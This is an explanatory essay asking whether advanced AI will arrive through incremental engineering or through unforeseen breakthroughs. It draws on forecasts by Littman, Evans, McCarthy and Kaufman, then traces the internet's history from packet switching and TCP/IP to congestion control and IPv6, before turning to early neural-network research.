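# Whether advanced AI will come by incremental engineering, as the internet did, or by breakthroughs nobody can yet foresee

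## The two pictures and the questions they combine

People who forecast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about what kind of work remains. Some expect an incremental path, on which practitioners can state each problem, and usually the kind of solution it needs, before they solve it. They expect the work to resemble the building of the internet, a long series of engineering steps in which practitioners could usually name the next problem. Several designs sometimes competed to solve it, as BLOG@CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* recounts. Others expect a breakthrough path, on which progress depends on ideas that nobody can yet state, so nobody knows how many are missing or when they will come.

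Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A system could have such an effect without matching people at everything. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives.

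Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions and reason. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training corrects them little by little. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Developers can improve a model by scaling, which means using more compute, data and parameters with broadly the same method. They can also find methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Scaling is incremental almost by definition. Algorithmic progress could belong to either path, since it includes both many small savings in compute and a single new design that nobody expected.

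### Littman, Evans and McCarthy on missing ideas

Jeff Kaufman spent most of July 2017 asking researchers about the risk from smarter-than-human AI. One of them was Michael Littman, a machine learning researcher and computer science professor at Brown University. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (Kaufman 2017) reports that Littman thought people would probably build machines as smart as humans at some point, but that the goal was very far off, mainly in the amount of technical and conceptual work left to do. Kaufman asked him about "prosaic AGI", which means AGI built with current techniques, chiefly deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), without discovering anything new about how intelligence works. Littman did not think this was possible. Working with deep learning had lowered his opinion of it, because when he tried to replicate results, he often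 found that they held only when a number of settings were in just the right range. He concluded that AGI was still many breakthroughs away.

In a follow-up email, Littman wrote that physicists can successfully extrapolate what happens when more energy or gravity is concentrated in one place. He thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a similar physical quantity and expect more raw computation to produce much more of it. If he was right, forecasters who extrapolate from the growth of computing power are making an error that better data would not fix.

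Littman's view of the technology has changed considerably since 2017, when he described it as brittle. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Michael Littman* in 2020, he still doubted that a deep learning network would become advanced AI if given enough compute, and he expected developers to learn things along the way that nobody yet knew. In 2025, by then a division director at the US National Science Foundation, he told the interviewer in Digital Disruption's *AI Expert Dr. Michael Littman* that earlier waves of AI had failed in the messy real world but that the current wave seemed able to handle it. He still thought the tools much better suited to supporting workers than to replacing them.

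The best-known wording of the breakthrough picture comes from the technology analyst Benedict Evans. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans (2024) wrote that every few decades since 1946, excitement about thinking machines had given way to disappointment, as progress with the approach of the day slowed and people realised that they needed "an unknown number of unknown further breakthroughs". His example of the excitement is the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Evans left open whether breakthroughs were still missing in 2024. Some experts thought that LLMs might scale all the way to AGI and others thought that they would not, and he expected all of them to admit that they did not know. He also warned against assuming that leading scientists must be wrong now because they were wrong before.

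Evans prefers to compare AI development with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and of rockets. They knew why a rocket did not explode, how to model the pressures in its combustion chamber, what would happen if they made it 25% bigger, and how far away the Moon was. Isaac Newton, given the specifications of the Saturn rocket, could in principle have calculated whether it would get there. According to Evans, AI developers do not know why LLMs work so well, how far LLMs can improve, or how far there is to go.

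The missing distance is the more serious of these gaps for a forecaster. Developers can partly make up for the lack of a theory of why models work by fitting formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute. Evans allowed for an empirical stage of AI in which people build and observe first and the theory comes later, much as Galileo came before Newton. But watching models improve doesn't show how far they are from AGI. In 2024 Evans thought that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and draw a line to the point where they meet. Better measures could prove him wrong about that. But he also suggested that "AGI" is a placeholder for something nobody can yet describe, and if so, nobody can measure the distance to it until someone can describe it.

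John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had already linked the need for new ideas to the difficulty of forecasting. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) took the goal to be programs that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans. He reported that a few people thought writing large numbers of programs of the existing kind and assembling vast knowledge bases would be enough. Most researchers believed that new fundamental ideas were necessary, "and therefore it cannot be predicted" when human-level intelligence will arrive. McCarthy himself thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) gave his estimate as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He answered no when the slides raised the question of whether a thousandfold increase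 in computer speed or bigger neural nets would be enough.

Progress since then has left that answer open to dispute. Neural networks did become far bigger, and they now learn a great deal from text, something McCarthy said in 2007 that programs could not do. But most current LLMs also rely on the transformer, a network design from 2017, and someone who agrees with McCarthy can count it as one of the ideas he was waiting for. The two sides agree on these facts but not on what "new fundamental idea" means.

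Littman, Evans and McCarthy also differ over how many ideas are missing. In 2017 Littman thought there were many, which implies a long wait. McCarthy said nobody could predict when the ideas would come, and his range began at five years. Evans's phrase leaves the number open, and it could turn out to be small.

Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described both possibilities to Kaufman in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). AGI might take a long time, he said, perhaps because it needs much more computing power or many new learning breakthroughs. It might take a short time if extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling turn out to be enough. He gave no odds for either case. In his slow case, a shortage of compute can delay AGI even if no idea is missing, a possibility that the comparison with the internet tends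 to hide.

By the middle of that month Kaufman had identified this as one of his interviewees' main disagreements. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) he asked, "Will AGI look like what we have now?" He thought this question largely separated researchers who considered safety work premature from those who wanted to make current systems safer. In *Technical Distance to AGI* (2017) he distinguished it from the question of time, which surveys of researchers had asked about. *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), his write-up that September, described the distance in terms of the breakthroughs or hardware improvements still to come. He judged AGI to be far away in both time and technical work, but admitted that very capable researchers confidently asserted things other researchers found absurd, and that he lacked the expertise to decide between them.

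### How large the steps are, who can see them, and how many remain

Kaufman's technical distance is a single quantity, but the comparison with the internet involves three separate questions: how large each step is, whether practitioners can see the next step in advance, and whether anyone knows how many steps remain. In many cases, a small step is hard to foresee or a large one is easy to foresee.

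The Moon landing was a large step that people planned. When President Kennedy proposed it in May 1961, the United States had about fifteen minutes of human spaceflight experience. Engineers could still divide the task into parts and state what each part had to do, and they finished in a little over eight years. But the step had not always been foreseeable. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how chemical reactions and the Earth's gravity were related. He wrote that human-level AI would stay out of reach for a long, long time, and that nobody would fly there on winged aircraft. His pessimism is justified only if current AI methods are like winged aircraft rather than early rockets, which is the point in dispute.

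Small steps can come as a surprise. The sticky note, a minor invention, grew out of a weak adhesive that a chemist at 3M made in 1968 while he was looking for a strong one. The company took years to find a use for the adhesive.

Littman had earlier described the steps toward human-level AI as both small and hard. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, an interview on the forum LessWrong from the early 2010s, he called human intelligence "layer upon layer of interacting subsystems", most of them complex and hard to get right. Getting one right would improve the whole system very little, but it would bring researchers a step closer. He expected the last five years before human-level AI to be "pretty boring". An outsider who watched only performance would see modest gains and might take each for routine engineering, even though it had required a difficult idea.

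The number of remaining steps is also a separate question. In 1986 the mathematician Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem, then about 350 years old, would follow from another conjecture. One step remained, and any specialist could state it, but nobody knew how to take it until Andrew Wiles, who completed his work in 1994. McCarthy, by contrast, could name next steps in AI without knowing how many there were. In the abstract of his lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he set out to characterise the tasks between existing programs and human-level AI, including representation and reasoning. The 2004 slides list more, such as reasoning about what would have happened if events had gone differently. He told the audience that his ideas were most likely not enough.

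A researcher can also identify a problem without foreseeing how it will be solved, as McCarthy did with the game of Go. Go programs still played very badly in 2007, and McCarthy attributed this to the need to divide a position into smaller ones, analyse these separately and then work out how they interact. He was confident that researchers would eventually overcome the weakness. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It combined search with neural networks that evaluated the whole board, and its designers had not programmed it to divide positions as McCarthy described.

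### What would count as a breakthrough

In ordinary speech, "breakthrough" is often just praise for whatever worked. A stricter, testable definition is a new method that is not a routine extension of existing ones and that greatly changes what given resources can achieve. An original idea that leaves performance unchanged does not qualify, nor does a program that wins because its owners bought a bigger computer. McCarthy made a complaint of this kind about chess, where programs such as IBM's Deep Blue did many millions of times as much computation to make up for a missing intellectual mechanism.

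Researchers can measure the effect on performance fairly directly, either by giving the old and new methods the same compute and data and comparing the results, or by working out how much more compute the old method needs to catch up. The threshold for a "great" improvement is a matter of choice, so anyone who counts breakthroughs has to state one. Deciding whether a method was a routine extension is harder, because almost every invention can be traced to earlier work once it exists. The most useful evidence is what practitioners wrote beforehand, in research proposals, lists of open problems and forecasts. The definition doesn't require surprise, so a method can be a breakthrough even if it solves a problem people had been stating for decades. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, came more than three centuries after Fermat stated it.

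If AI is on an incremental path, researchers' lists of open problems should get shorter over time, and the solutions should be roughly the kind they expected. Scaling should keep improving results while methods stay much the same. If AI is on a breakthrough path, progress should stall despite extra compute and data, then jump when somebody introduces a method nobody had planned. The lists should also tend to grow even as researchers solve the problems on them. Evans gives a history rather like this, in which each supposed route to general intelligence turned out to be "just more software" or did not work at all.

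A smooth curve of overall performance is weaker evidence of incremental engineering than it looks. It bears on the size of the steps but does not show whether anyone foresaw them. Unforeseen ideas can produce a smooth curve if they arrive often and each adds a little, and so can a few large ideas that spread slowly from one developer to the next.

### Why a forecaster needs to know

A forecaster can estimate when incremental engineering will reach a goal by extending a trend. If performance has risen at a steady rate, the causes of the rise will last, and the goal lies at a known point on the same scale, the forecaster can divide the remaining distance by the rate. This method doesn't work when the goal requires an idea nobody has had yet, because the lack of that idea doesn't show in performance data until progress stops, and nobody can measure partial progress towards it. The forecaster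 then has to rely on how often comparable ideas have come in the past and a guess about how many more the goal requires.

Extending a steady trend can predict a result that would require an idea nobody has yet had. In the LessWrong interview, Littman put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2050. He later told the interview's readers that he had mostly been joking and had taken the year from a graph about 3-SAT, a problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Trying every assignment takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps. Over twenty or thirty years, researchers had found algorithms that needed only cⁿ steps, for smaller and smaller values of *c*, and the decline fitted a straight line that dropped below 1 in 2050. If *c* really fell that far, the time would stop growing exponentially with *n*. That would prove P = NP, which most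 computer scientists believe to be false. The improvements on the graph were real, but no known idea would extend them that far. Littman added that he did not put much trust in predictions from such a graph.

The lack of a trend widens the range of possible dates for AGI in both directions, as in McCarthy's range of five to 500 years. To conclude that AGI is distant, one must also assume that many ideas remain to be found or that they come slowly. People who assume this can still give probabilities. In the same interview, Littman also gave 2062 for an even chance and 2112 for a 90% chance.

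A forecaster can make some decisions without settling which path AI is on. Kaufman guessed, before asking his interviewees, that most of them would accept two thresholds. If current systems had a 10% chance of leading to AGI within ten years, research on making such systems safe would be very important. If the chance was below 1%, the same research would be interesting and useful for present purposes but would not deserve priority on altruistic grounds. Either estimate is compatible with thinking that AGI will probably need breakthroughs, so two people who agree on that could still disagree about what to work on now.

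## How the internet was built, and how much of it was foreseen

The comparison between AI and the internet depends on the historical claim that the internet's builders could usually name the next problem before they solved it. Several of them have described their work. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) covers the work from the early 1960s on. Two of its nine co-authors, Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, designed TCP/IP, the protocol, or agreed set of rules, by which computers on the internet exchange data. David Clark, who took over responsibility for the internet's architecture in 1981, explained the reasoning behind the design in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). In 2013 he added a commentary on what he and his colleagues had missed.

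These are recollections by people whose project succeeded. Documents written before each step are better evidence of foresight, and the internet has many of them. Since 1969, network researchers have circulated ideas in numbered notes called Requests for Comments, or RFCs.

### From packets to a common protocol

The telephone network of the 1960s reserved a path, called a circuit, between two callers for the whole call. Computers send data in short bursts, so a circuit between two of them sits idle most of the time. Packet switching lets many users share the same lines. The sender cuts the data into short labelled blocks, called packets, and switching machines store each packet briefly and forward it towards its destination.

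Leiner and colleagues report that three groups worked on packet switching in parallel without knowing of one another. Work began at MIT in 1961, under Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation in 1962, and under Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1964. Baran wanted a secure military voice network, while Davies wanted better access to shared computers. Leonard Kleinrock, who did the MIT work, co-wrote the history, and Davies later disputed that Kleinrock's work came first. When several people find the same solution independently, it was probably within reach of anyone who studied the problem closely. In 1965, Lawrence Roberts and Thomas Merrill linked a computer in Massachusetts to one in California by dial-up telephone. The computers worked well together, but the telephone circuit was completely unsuited to the job.

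The next step most resembled a planned engineering project. Roberts joined the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), in late 1966 and published his plan for a network, the ARPANET, in 1967. The agency invited bids for the switching machines in August 1968. Bolt Beranek and Newman won the contract that December and installed the first machine in September 1969. By the end of the year the network connected four computers.

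Those computers still needed a common way to exchange data. A working group finished the first host protocol, the Network Control Protocol (NCP), in December 1970, and the ARPANET's sites adopted it over the next two years. NCP's designers assumed that the ARPANET would be the only network and would be so reliable that the computers attached to it would not need to check for errors. If the network lost a packet, the protocol stopped.

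Both assumptions failed as soon as Kahn, who joined DARPA in 1972, wanted to connect the ARPANET to a network of packet radios, which lost data whenever a vehicle entered a tunnel. The Internet Society's edition of the Leiner history lists four ground rules from his early thinking. Each network would join without changing internally. The system would make its best effort to deliver each packet, and the source would resend any that were lost. The machines connecting the networks, now called routers, would keep no record of individual conversations. Nobody would control the whole system. The history also lists problems he still had to solve, such as how to handle duplicate packets and assign addresses worldwide. In 1973 Kahn recruited Cerf to work out the details, and they published the design in 1974.

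This is strong evidence for the incremental picture, but the design of 1974 differed from the one that spread. Cerf and Kahn described a single protocol, TCP, and its first implementation offered only reliable delivery in the right order. This suited file transfer but not speech. A protocol that guarantees delivery has to hold back everything behind a missing packet until a replacement arrives. That wait can ruin a conversation, whereas a listener barely notices a short silence. TCP also didn't suit a program for finding faults across the network, which had to work when little else was getting through. The designers therefore split the protocol in two. IP, the Internet Protocol, carries single packets without guarantees, and TCP runs on top of it for programs that need reliability.

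Clark notes that the 1974 paper did not contain this division and did not particularly emphasize the datagram, a packet whose delivery is not guaranteed, which later became the defining feature of the design. He attributes both changes to repeated building and testing. The designers knew what problem they were solving, but found much of the answer by trying things out.

The designers also underestimated how many networks would join. They expected only a small number of national networks, so they gave each address eight bits to identify the network, enough for 256. Local networks began to appear within a few years, and by 1995 the internet contained more than 50,000 networks. In the mid-1970s someone had proposed variable-length addresses, which Clark thinks would have served much better in the long run. The designers rejected them because the routers of the day would have struggled to read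 them at full speed.

The Defense Department made TCP/IP a standard in 1980. Every computer on the ARPANET had to switch to it from NCP on 1 January 1983, about ten years after Kahn and Cerf began designing it. The community had planned the change for several years, and it went surprisingly smoothly.

### Names and routes

Growth forced the next two steps. People used names for computers instead of numerical addresses, and the network's information centre kept one table matching all the names to addresses. As local networks multiplied, a single table became unworkable. By 1981 engineers were discussing in RFCs how to divide names into domains, and in 1983 Paul Mockapetris published the design of the Domain Name System, which spreads the table over many computers. Each one handles its own part of a name such as www.acm.org. Anyone who watched the table grow could have predicted the problem,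 and dividing the table was a natural solution.

Routing had a similar problem. At first every router ran the same algorithm to find paths through the whole internet, which became impractical as the number of networks grew. Engineers then let each region choose its own method for routing internal traffic and used a separate protocol, first described in 1982, to connect the regions.

This solved the problem of size, but organisations also wanted to decide whose traffic they would carry, and in 1988 they could do so only by setting tables by hand. Clark predicted then that new tools for managing resources across many organisations would probably be the most important change to the architecture in the next few years. Practitioners knew what they wanted, but 25 years later they still had no good way to get it. Clark wrote in 2013 that "we are not really yet beyond that stage", and that he couldn't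 tell whether the cause was poor design or the difficulty of the task.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

When a computer sends data by TCP, the receiver returns a short acknowledgement of what has arrived. The sender may have only a limited amount of unacknowledged data, called the window, in transit at any time. If no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. In the mid-1980s the receiver set the size of the window according to how much data it could hold, and the sender had no good way to determine how much the network in between could carry.

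When too many senders use one router, packets wait in its queue, acknowledgements come back later, and some timers run out for packets that are merely waiting. The senders then add duplicates to the queue, which delays everything further. Nagle (1984) described this process in an RFC, *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, and called it congestion collapse. He worked at Ford Aerospace, whose private network had far less spare capacity than the ARPANET. He and his colleagues had deliberately pushed that network into collapse and found that it stayed there, transmitting every packet several times. Larger memories in the routers would make things worse, since more duplicates would fit in the queue before a router dropped any. Nagle wrote that most people had not recognised the problem because the ARPANET's spare capacity hid it.

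The collapse came in October 1986, 33 months after Nagle's memo. Jacobson (1988) reports in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* that data flow between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 to 40 bits per second. The internet then had about 10,000 users, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. In a November 1988 revision under the same title, Jacobson and Karels (1988) still described routers dropping 10% of incoming packets as a common sight. Clark's rule of thumb that year was that losing one packet in a hundred was reasonable, but losing one in ten called for a remedy.

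Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, worked on the problem with Michael Karels, who helped maintain Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. They started from a principle Jacobson called the conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily with a full window, a new packet should enter the network only when an old one leaves. The principle can fail in three ways. The connection may never reach a steady flow, the sender may send a new packet before an old one has left, or the path may lack the capacity for the window in use.

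They dealt with the first failure by making connections start slowly. The sender begins with a window of one packet and widens it by one packet for every acknowledgement, so the window doubles with each round trip. Reaching a window of *W* packets takes about *R* log₂ *W*, where *R* is the round-trip time. Before this change, a computer on a fast local network could send a burst of eight packets at 200 times the speed of the path ahead. In one test, the old software used 35% of the available capacity for new data and sent some of the data five times.

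The second failure came from the timer that senders used to decide when to repeat a packet. The standard recommended setting it to twice the average round-trip time. In queueing theory, both the average and its variation grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. Jacobson calculated that the recommended timer could cope with loads of up to about 30% of capacity. At 75%, round-trip times should vary by a factor of sixteen, and senders would repeat many packets that were late rather than lost. The new software measured both the average and the variation and used them to set the timer.

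For the third failure the sender has to discover how much the path can carry. Let *L*ᵢ be the average length of the queue during interval *i*. In an uncongested network it stays near a constant *N*. In a congested one, part of the earlier load is still waiting, so

*L*ᵢ = *N* + γ*L*ᵢ₋₁

where γ measures how much is left over and what effect it has, including the duplicates it causes. If γ is large, the queue grows exponentially, and the senders must cut back at least as fast. Jacobson therefore made each sender multiply its window by a fraction when it detects congestion, and add a small constant when it does not:

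on congestion: *W* → *W*/2

otherwise, once per round trip: *W* → *W* + 1

A sender that cuts its window from 16 packets to 8 needs eight round trips to get back to 16. It has to keep testing for room because the network doesn't signal when capacity becomes free. Multiplying the window on the way up as well would overshoot, since a network fills up much faster than it recovers. Jacobson stated that adding a constant was best but admitted that he gave no justification. Repeated cuts also bring competing senders closer to equal shares. If two senders with windows of 12 and 4 packets detect congestion together, they drop to 6 and 2, which halves the gap between them, and adding one packet each leaves the gap unchanged.

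The sender treats a lost packet as the sign of congestion. Jacobson reasoned that far less than 1% of packets were damaged in transit on most paths, so a loss nearly always meant a full queue. Routers already dropped packets when their queues were full, so neither the routers nor the packet format had to change. The rule took three lines of code. In practice the software combines it with the gentle start. After a timeout the window falls to one packet, doubles each round trip until it reaches half its old size, and then grows by one packet per round trip.

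Jacobson tested the rule by having four computers each send a megabyte over one shared link. Without the rule, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and only 75% of the link's capacity carried new data. With it, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the senders used the whole link after briefly adjusting. He had chosen the conditions to provoke congestion, though he thought them close to common practice. The rule raised throughput by about a third, far less than the 800-fold fall in October 1986 might suggest. It was most useful for preventing the rare state in which the network hardly worked.

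Nagle had named the problem and explained its mechanism almost three years earlier, but he expected a different solution, in which routers would send a warning message called Source Quench before their queues filled up. He thought discarding packets was an undesirable way to control congestion because it wasted capacity and might itself lead to collapse. Jacobson's successful method, however, depended on discarded packets as its signal of congestion. According to Clark, Source Quench never proved useful and may have been a bad idea.

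Jacobson's method was also less of a leap than its effect suggests. He and Karels copied the rule for changing the window from a scheme by Raj Jain and colleagues that they had heard presented. That scheme needed an extra bit in every packet and a change to every router, and they found a way to do without both. Their gentle start closely resembled another algorithm of Jain's, which was several months older, but they hadn't known about it. Whether the method counts as a breakthrough depends on how much weight one gives to what they borrowed.

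Clark's 1988 paper, which appeared at the same conference as Jacobson's, does not mention congestion, though in 2013 he recalled that congestion had been so bad that the internet was in danger of not working. Researchers were still working on the problem in 1994, when they proposed that senders should also treat growing delay as a warning, according to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*. The idea was controversial at first, but several later methods take delay into account.

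### The Web, and the eight steps compared

The Web came from outside the network's own programme. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in 1989 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where staff kept losing track of documents as people and projects changed. *Disappearing frameworks explained* (2023) describes how his system combined information retrieval with hypertext, text containing links to other text. Douglas Engelbart's project had already built an early hypertext system at the site that became the ARPANET's second computer centre in 1969, twenty years before Berners-Lee proposed the combination of hypertext and networking that spread.

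The Web took off after the release of the Mosaic browser in 1993, according to *Traffic Dynamics of Computer Networks* (2008). Leiner and colleagues write that many of the people working on the Web did not think of themselves as primarily network researchers. The internet's designers still deserve some credit for foresight, because they tried to build a general service that would support applications they could not name in advance and that others would invent.

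| Step | What forced it | Could practitioners name the problem beforehand? | Did they know the solution? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet switching | Circuits stood idle between bursts of computer data | Yes, in three separate groups | No, each group had to invent it | Several years, from 1961 to 1967 |
| ARPANET | Researchers wanted to share expensive computers | Yes | Yes, in outline | Two years from published plan to first machine |
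| First host protocol | Computers of different makes had no common way to exchange data | Yes | Largely | About three years, to 1972 |
| TCP/IP | The first protocol could not reach beyond the ARPANET | Yes, from 1972 | Partly; testing led to the split between TCP and IP | About ten years, to the switchover in 1983 |
| Domain names | One table could not hold every computer's name | Yes | Yes, in outline | About two years to a design, longer to adopt |
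| Routing between networks | One algorithm could not cope with so many networks | Yes | Yes for size, no for control over whose traffic to carry | First version in 1982; control still poor in 2013 |
| Congestion control | Repeated packets choked the network | Yes, but few did | No, Nagle expected another signal | Under two years from the collapse to Jacobson's paper |
| The Web | CERN's staff lost track of documents | Yes at CERN, but not as a task for the network's programme | Hypertext existed, but not in this form | Four years from proposal to Mosaic |

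The table supports the comparison on one point, that somebody had stated each problem before its solution arrived. The record on solutions is more mixed, and most of the community learned of the congestion problem from the failure itself.

### Resistance, rival standards and a failed forecast

A list of successful steps leaves out the people who disagreed at the time. Baran tried for years to interest AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, but its engineers told him that his network could not work. They were experts in communication, yet in 1964 they would not have named packet switching as the next step. Some later criticism from the telephone industry was justified. Clark recalls friends in the industry asking why internet packets contained nothing to help operators find faults and manage the network. In 2013 he conceded that the designers had not known what such features would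 be, and he was still not sure that anyone did.

People also disagreed about which protocols to use. In the late 1970s the International Organization for Standardization began work on a rival set, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which many governments expected to replace TCP/IP. From 1990, the US government required its agencies to buy OSI products. Xerox, IBM and Digital Equipment each had their own designs, and scientific agencies built separate networks that couldn't exchange data with one another.

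TCP/IP won partly because of particular decisions. In 1985 Dennis Jennings, who was spending a year at the US National Science Foundation, helped it decide to require TCP/IP on its new national network, NSFNET, on which it spent $200 million between 1986 and 1995. In *Kenneth G. Wilson* (2014), a memoir of the physicist, George Strawn, one of the officials who later guided the network, recalls that Wilson was an influential advocate of TCP/IP on the 1982 task force that recommended it. The story is second-hand and was told long after the event, but it suggests that the choice still needed an advocate. Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula, writing on BLOG@CACM, give a technical explanation, that TCP/IP was lightweight, pragmatic and could work everywhere. Cerf is not a neutral judge of his own protocol, but both explanations can be true.

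Even the internet's own engineers misjudged OSI. In 1987 they needed a standard way to manage routers remotely. After a series of meetings, they pursued a simple protocol, SNMP, as the near-term solution and an OSI protocol, CMIP, as the longer-term one. A decade later SNMP was in almost universal use. The engineers had identified the problem correctly and planned explicitly for both steps, but the move to CMIP never happened.

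Robert Metcalfe made the opposite mistake. He had developed Ethernet, the dominant technology for local networks, at Xerox in 1973. In December 1995 he predicted in a magazine column that the internet would collapse catastrophically during 1996. There were outages that year but no general collapse, and in 1997 he blended the column with water and swallowed it in front of a conference audience. An expert who correctly identifies a problem may still be wrong about whether others will solve it in time. Overload was a real danger, as the events of 1986 had shown, but engineers were also adding capacity very quickly. Over the eight and a half years to 1995, they had raised the speed of the NSFNET backbone's links from 56,000 bits per second to 45 million.

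### What Licklider and Taylor foresaw

The best evidence of long-range foresight is in predictions of how people would use the network. In August 1962 J.C.R. Licklider of MIT wrote a series of memos about a "Galactic Network", through which everyone could quickly reach data and programs from any site. No such network existed. In a 1968 essay on the computer as a communication device, Licklider and Robert Taylor, who by then directed ARPA's computing research, predicted that people would soon communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. They also predicted that online communities would form around common interests instead of a common location.

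"The Computer as a Communication Device" was right about much, but not everything. It suggests, half in jest, that unemployment would vanish because adapting the network's software to each new generation of computers would keep everyone busy. It also didn't lay out the engineering steps. An engineer could not have worked out from its forecast of online communities that TCP should be split from IP, or that the sending window should be halved after a lost packet.

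Licklider also had unusual power to make his forecast come true. In October 1962 he became the first head of ARPA's computer research programme, and he convinced Ivan Sutherland, Taylor and Roberts, who later led it, that networks mattered. Ronda Hauben, a historian of the early internet, says in the interview *Remembering Netizens* (2022) that the vision in the 1968 essay inspired the people who later built interactive computing and the networks. Because Licklider influenced the people who carried out his forecast, it was partly a plan, and its success is weaker evidence that an outside observer could have predicted the result.

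A main aim of the ARPANET plan was to let researchers use distant computers, and it gave less weight to communication between people. Ray Tomlinson wrote the basic software for network email in March 1972 because the ARPANET's developers needed an easy way to coordinate their work. Email was the network's largest application for more than a decade.

### IPv6, a known step that has taken decades

An IP address originally had 32 bits, which allowed about 4.3 billion addresses. By the early 1990s engineers could see that these would run out, and in December 1995 they published a specification for a new version of the protocol, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. Adoption required no further ideas, but it was slow. When large companies formally launched IPv6 in June 2012, more than a year after the central pool of old addresses had run out, fewer than 1% of Google's users reached it over IPv6. In 2025,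 thirty years after the specification, the share was just under half. The share of traffic tends to be lower than the share of users.

Adoption has been slow because early adopters have to run both versions and gain little until others follow. They need both because a computer with only a new address cannot talk directly to one with only an old address. Engineers also found a way to let many computers share one old address, which made the shortage easier to live with. Clark points out that the address format is one of the most basic agreements in the design, so changing it amounts to changing the architecture. The 1983 switchover was just as basic a change, but it involved only a few hundred computers, and the Defense Department could set a date for all of them.

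The word "engineering" tends to blur the difference between knowing what the next step is and knowing when it will happen. If the next step is fully known, a forecaster doesn't have to wonder whether anyone will think of it, but the date still depends on who has to adopt it, what they gain and whether anyone can make them. These factors added decades to the adoption of IPv6.

### How far the comparison holds, and what hindsight adds

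The comparison with the internet combines three questions, and the history supports the incremental view most clearly on the size of the steps. After packet switching, most steps were modest changes to a working system, and two of the most valuable took only a few lines of code. The history only partly supports the claim that the steps were foreseen. Practitioners usually knew the problem a few years ahead, but they were often wrong about the solution, and the Web was not on the network programme's list.

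Nobody knew how many steps remained in building the internet. Clark's 1988 list of seven goals for the architecture does not contain the word "security", but security came first among the ten goals on the new list he drew up around 2008. The list grew largely because more people used the network for more things. A growing list of open problems in AI would therefore be ambiguous evidence, since it could mean either that progress depends on breakthroughs or that more people are using AI for more things.

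The internet's builders didn't need to know how much work remained, because they had no fixed end point. Each version was useful, and the US Federal Networking Council did not formally define the word "Internet" until October 1995. Forecasting AGI means fixing the goal in advance and estimating how far away it is, and the history of the internet cannot provide that estimate.

The internet's development also looks more orderly now than it did to the people involved. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told different groups different endings. Each group tended to judge that the ending it had heard had been more likely in advance. Readers of the internet's history know the ending too, so they can easily pick out the documents that pointed to it, such as Licklider's memos, and forget the plans for OSI.

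People also attribute purposes to projects after the fact. According to Leiner and colleagues, the common story that the ARPANET was designed to survive a nuclear war is a false rumour that grew out of Baran's separate study at RAND, although later work on connecting networks did emphasise keeping them running when parts failed.

The same thing can happen inside a design, as a small decision about TCP shows. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, not the packets, and Clark records three reasons. The first was to allow control signals to be mixed into the stream of data, an idea the designers later dropped. The second was to let TCP break packets into smaller pieces, a job that moved to IP. The third was to let a sender combine many small packets into one when resending them. The designers did not know at the time whether this would matter, but it turned out to be critical because some computers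 sent floods of packets containing a single byte. Someone who saw only the finished protocol might reasonably conclude that its designers had foreseen those floods.

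## How AI methods have developed: new ideas or accumulated small ones

The internet's builders usually knew their next problem but often misjudged its solution. AI researchers have had a similar experience, but their ideas took much longer to become useful. LLMs descend from work on artificial neurons in the 1940s, and researchers published some of the methods LLMs use decades before anyone could get much out of them. A forecaster needs to know what caused those delays, because faster chips arrive more predictably than new ideas.

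### Backpropagation and the delay before deep learning

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a mathematical neuron that switches on when its inputs pass a threshold. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the strength of such a neuron's connections based on experience. The New York Times called the perceptron the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

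A perceptron with one adjustable layer cannot even learn to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. By the 1960s it was clear that interesting computations would need several layers, according to *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of the physicist John Hopfield. Researchers could therefore name the next problem, which was to work out which connections to change, and by how much, when a network of many layers gives a wrong answer.

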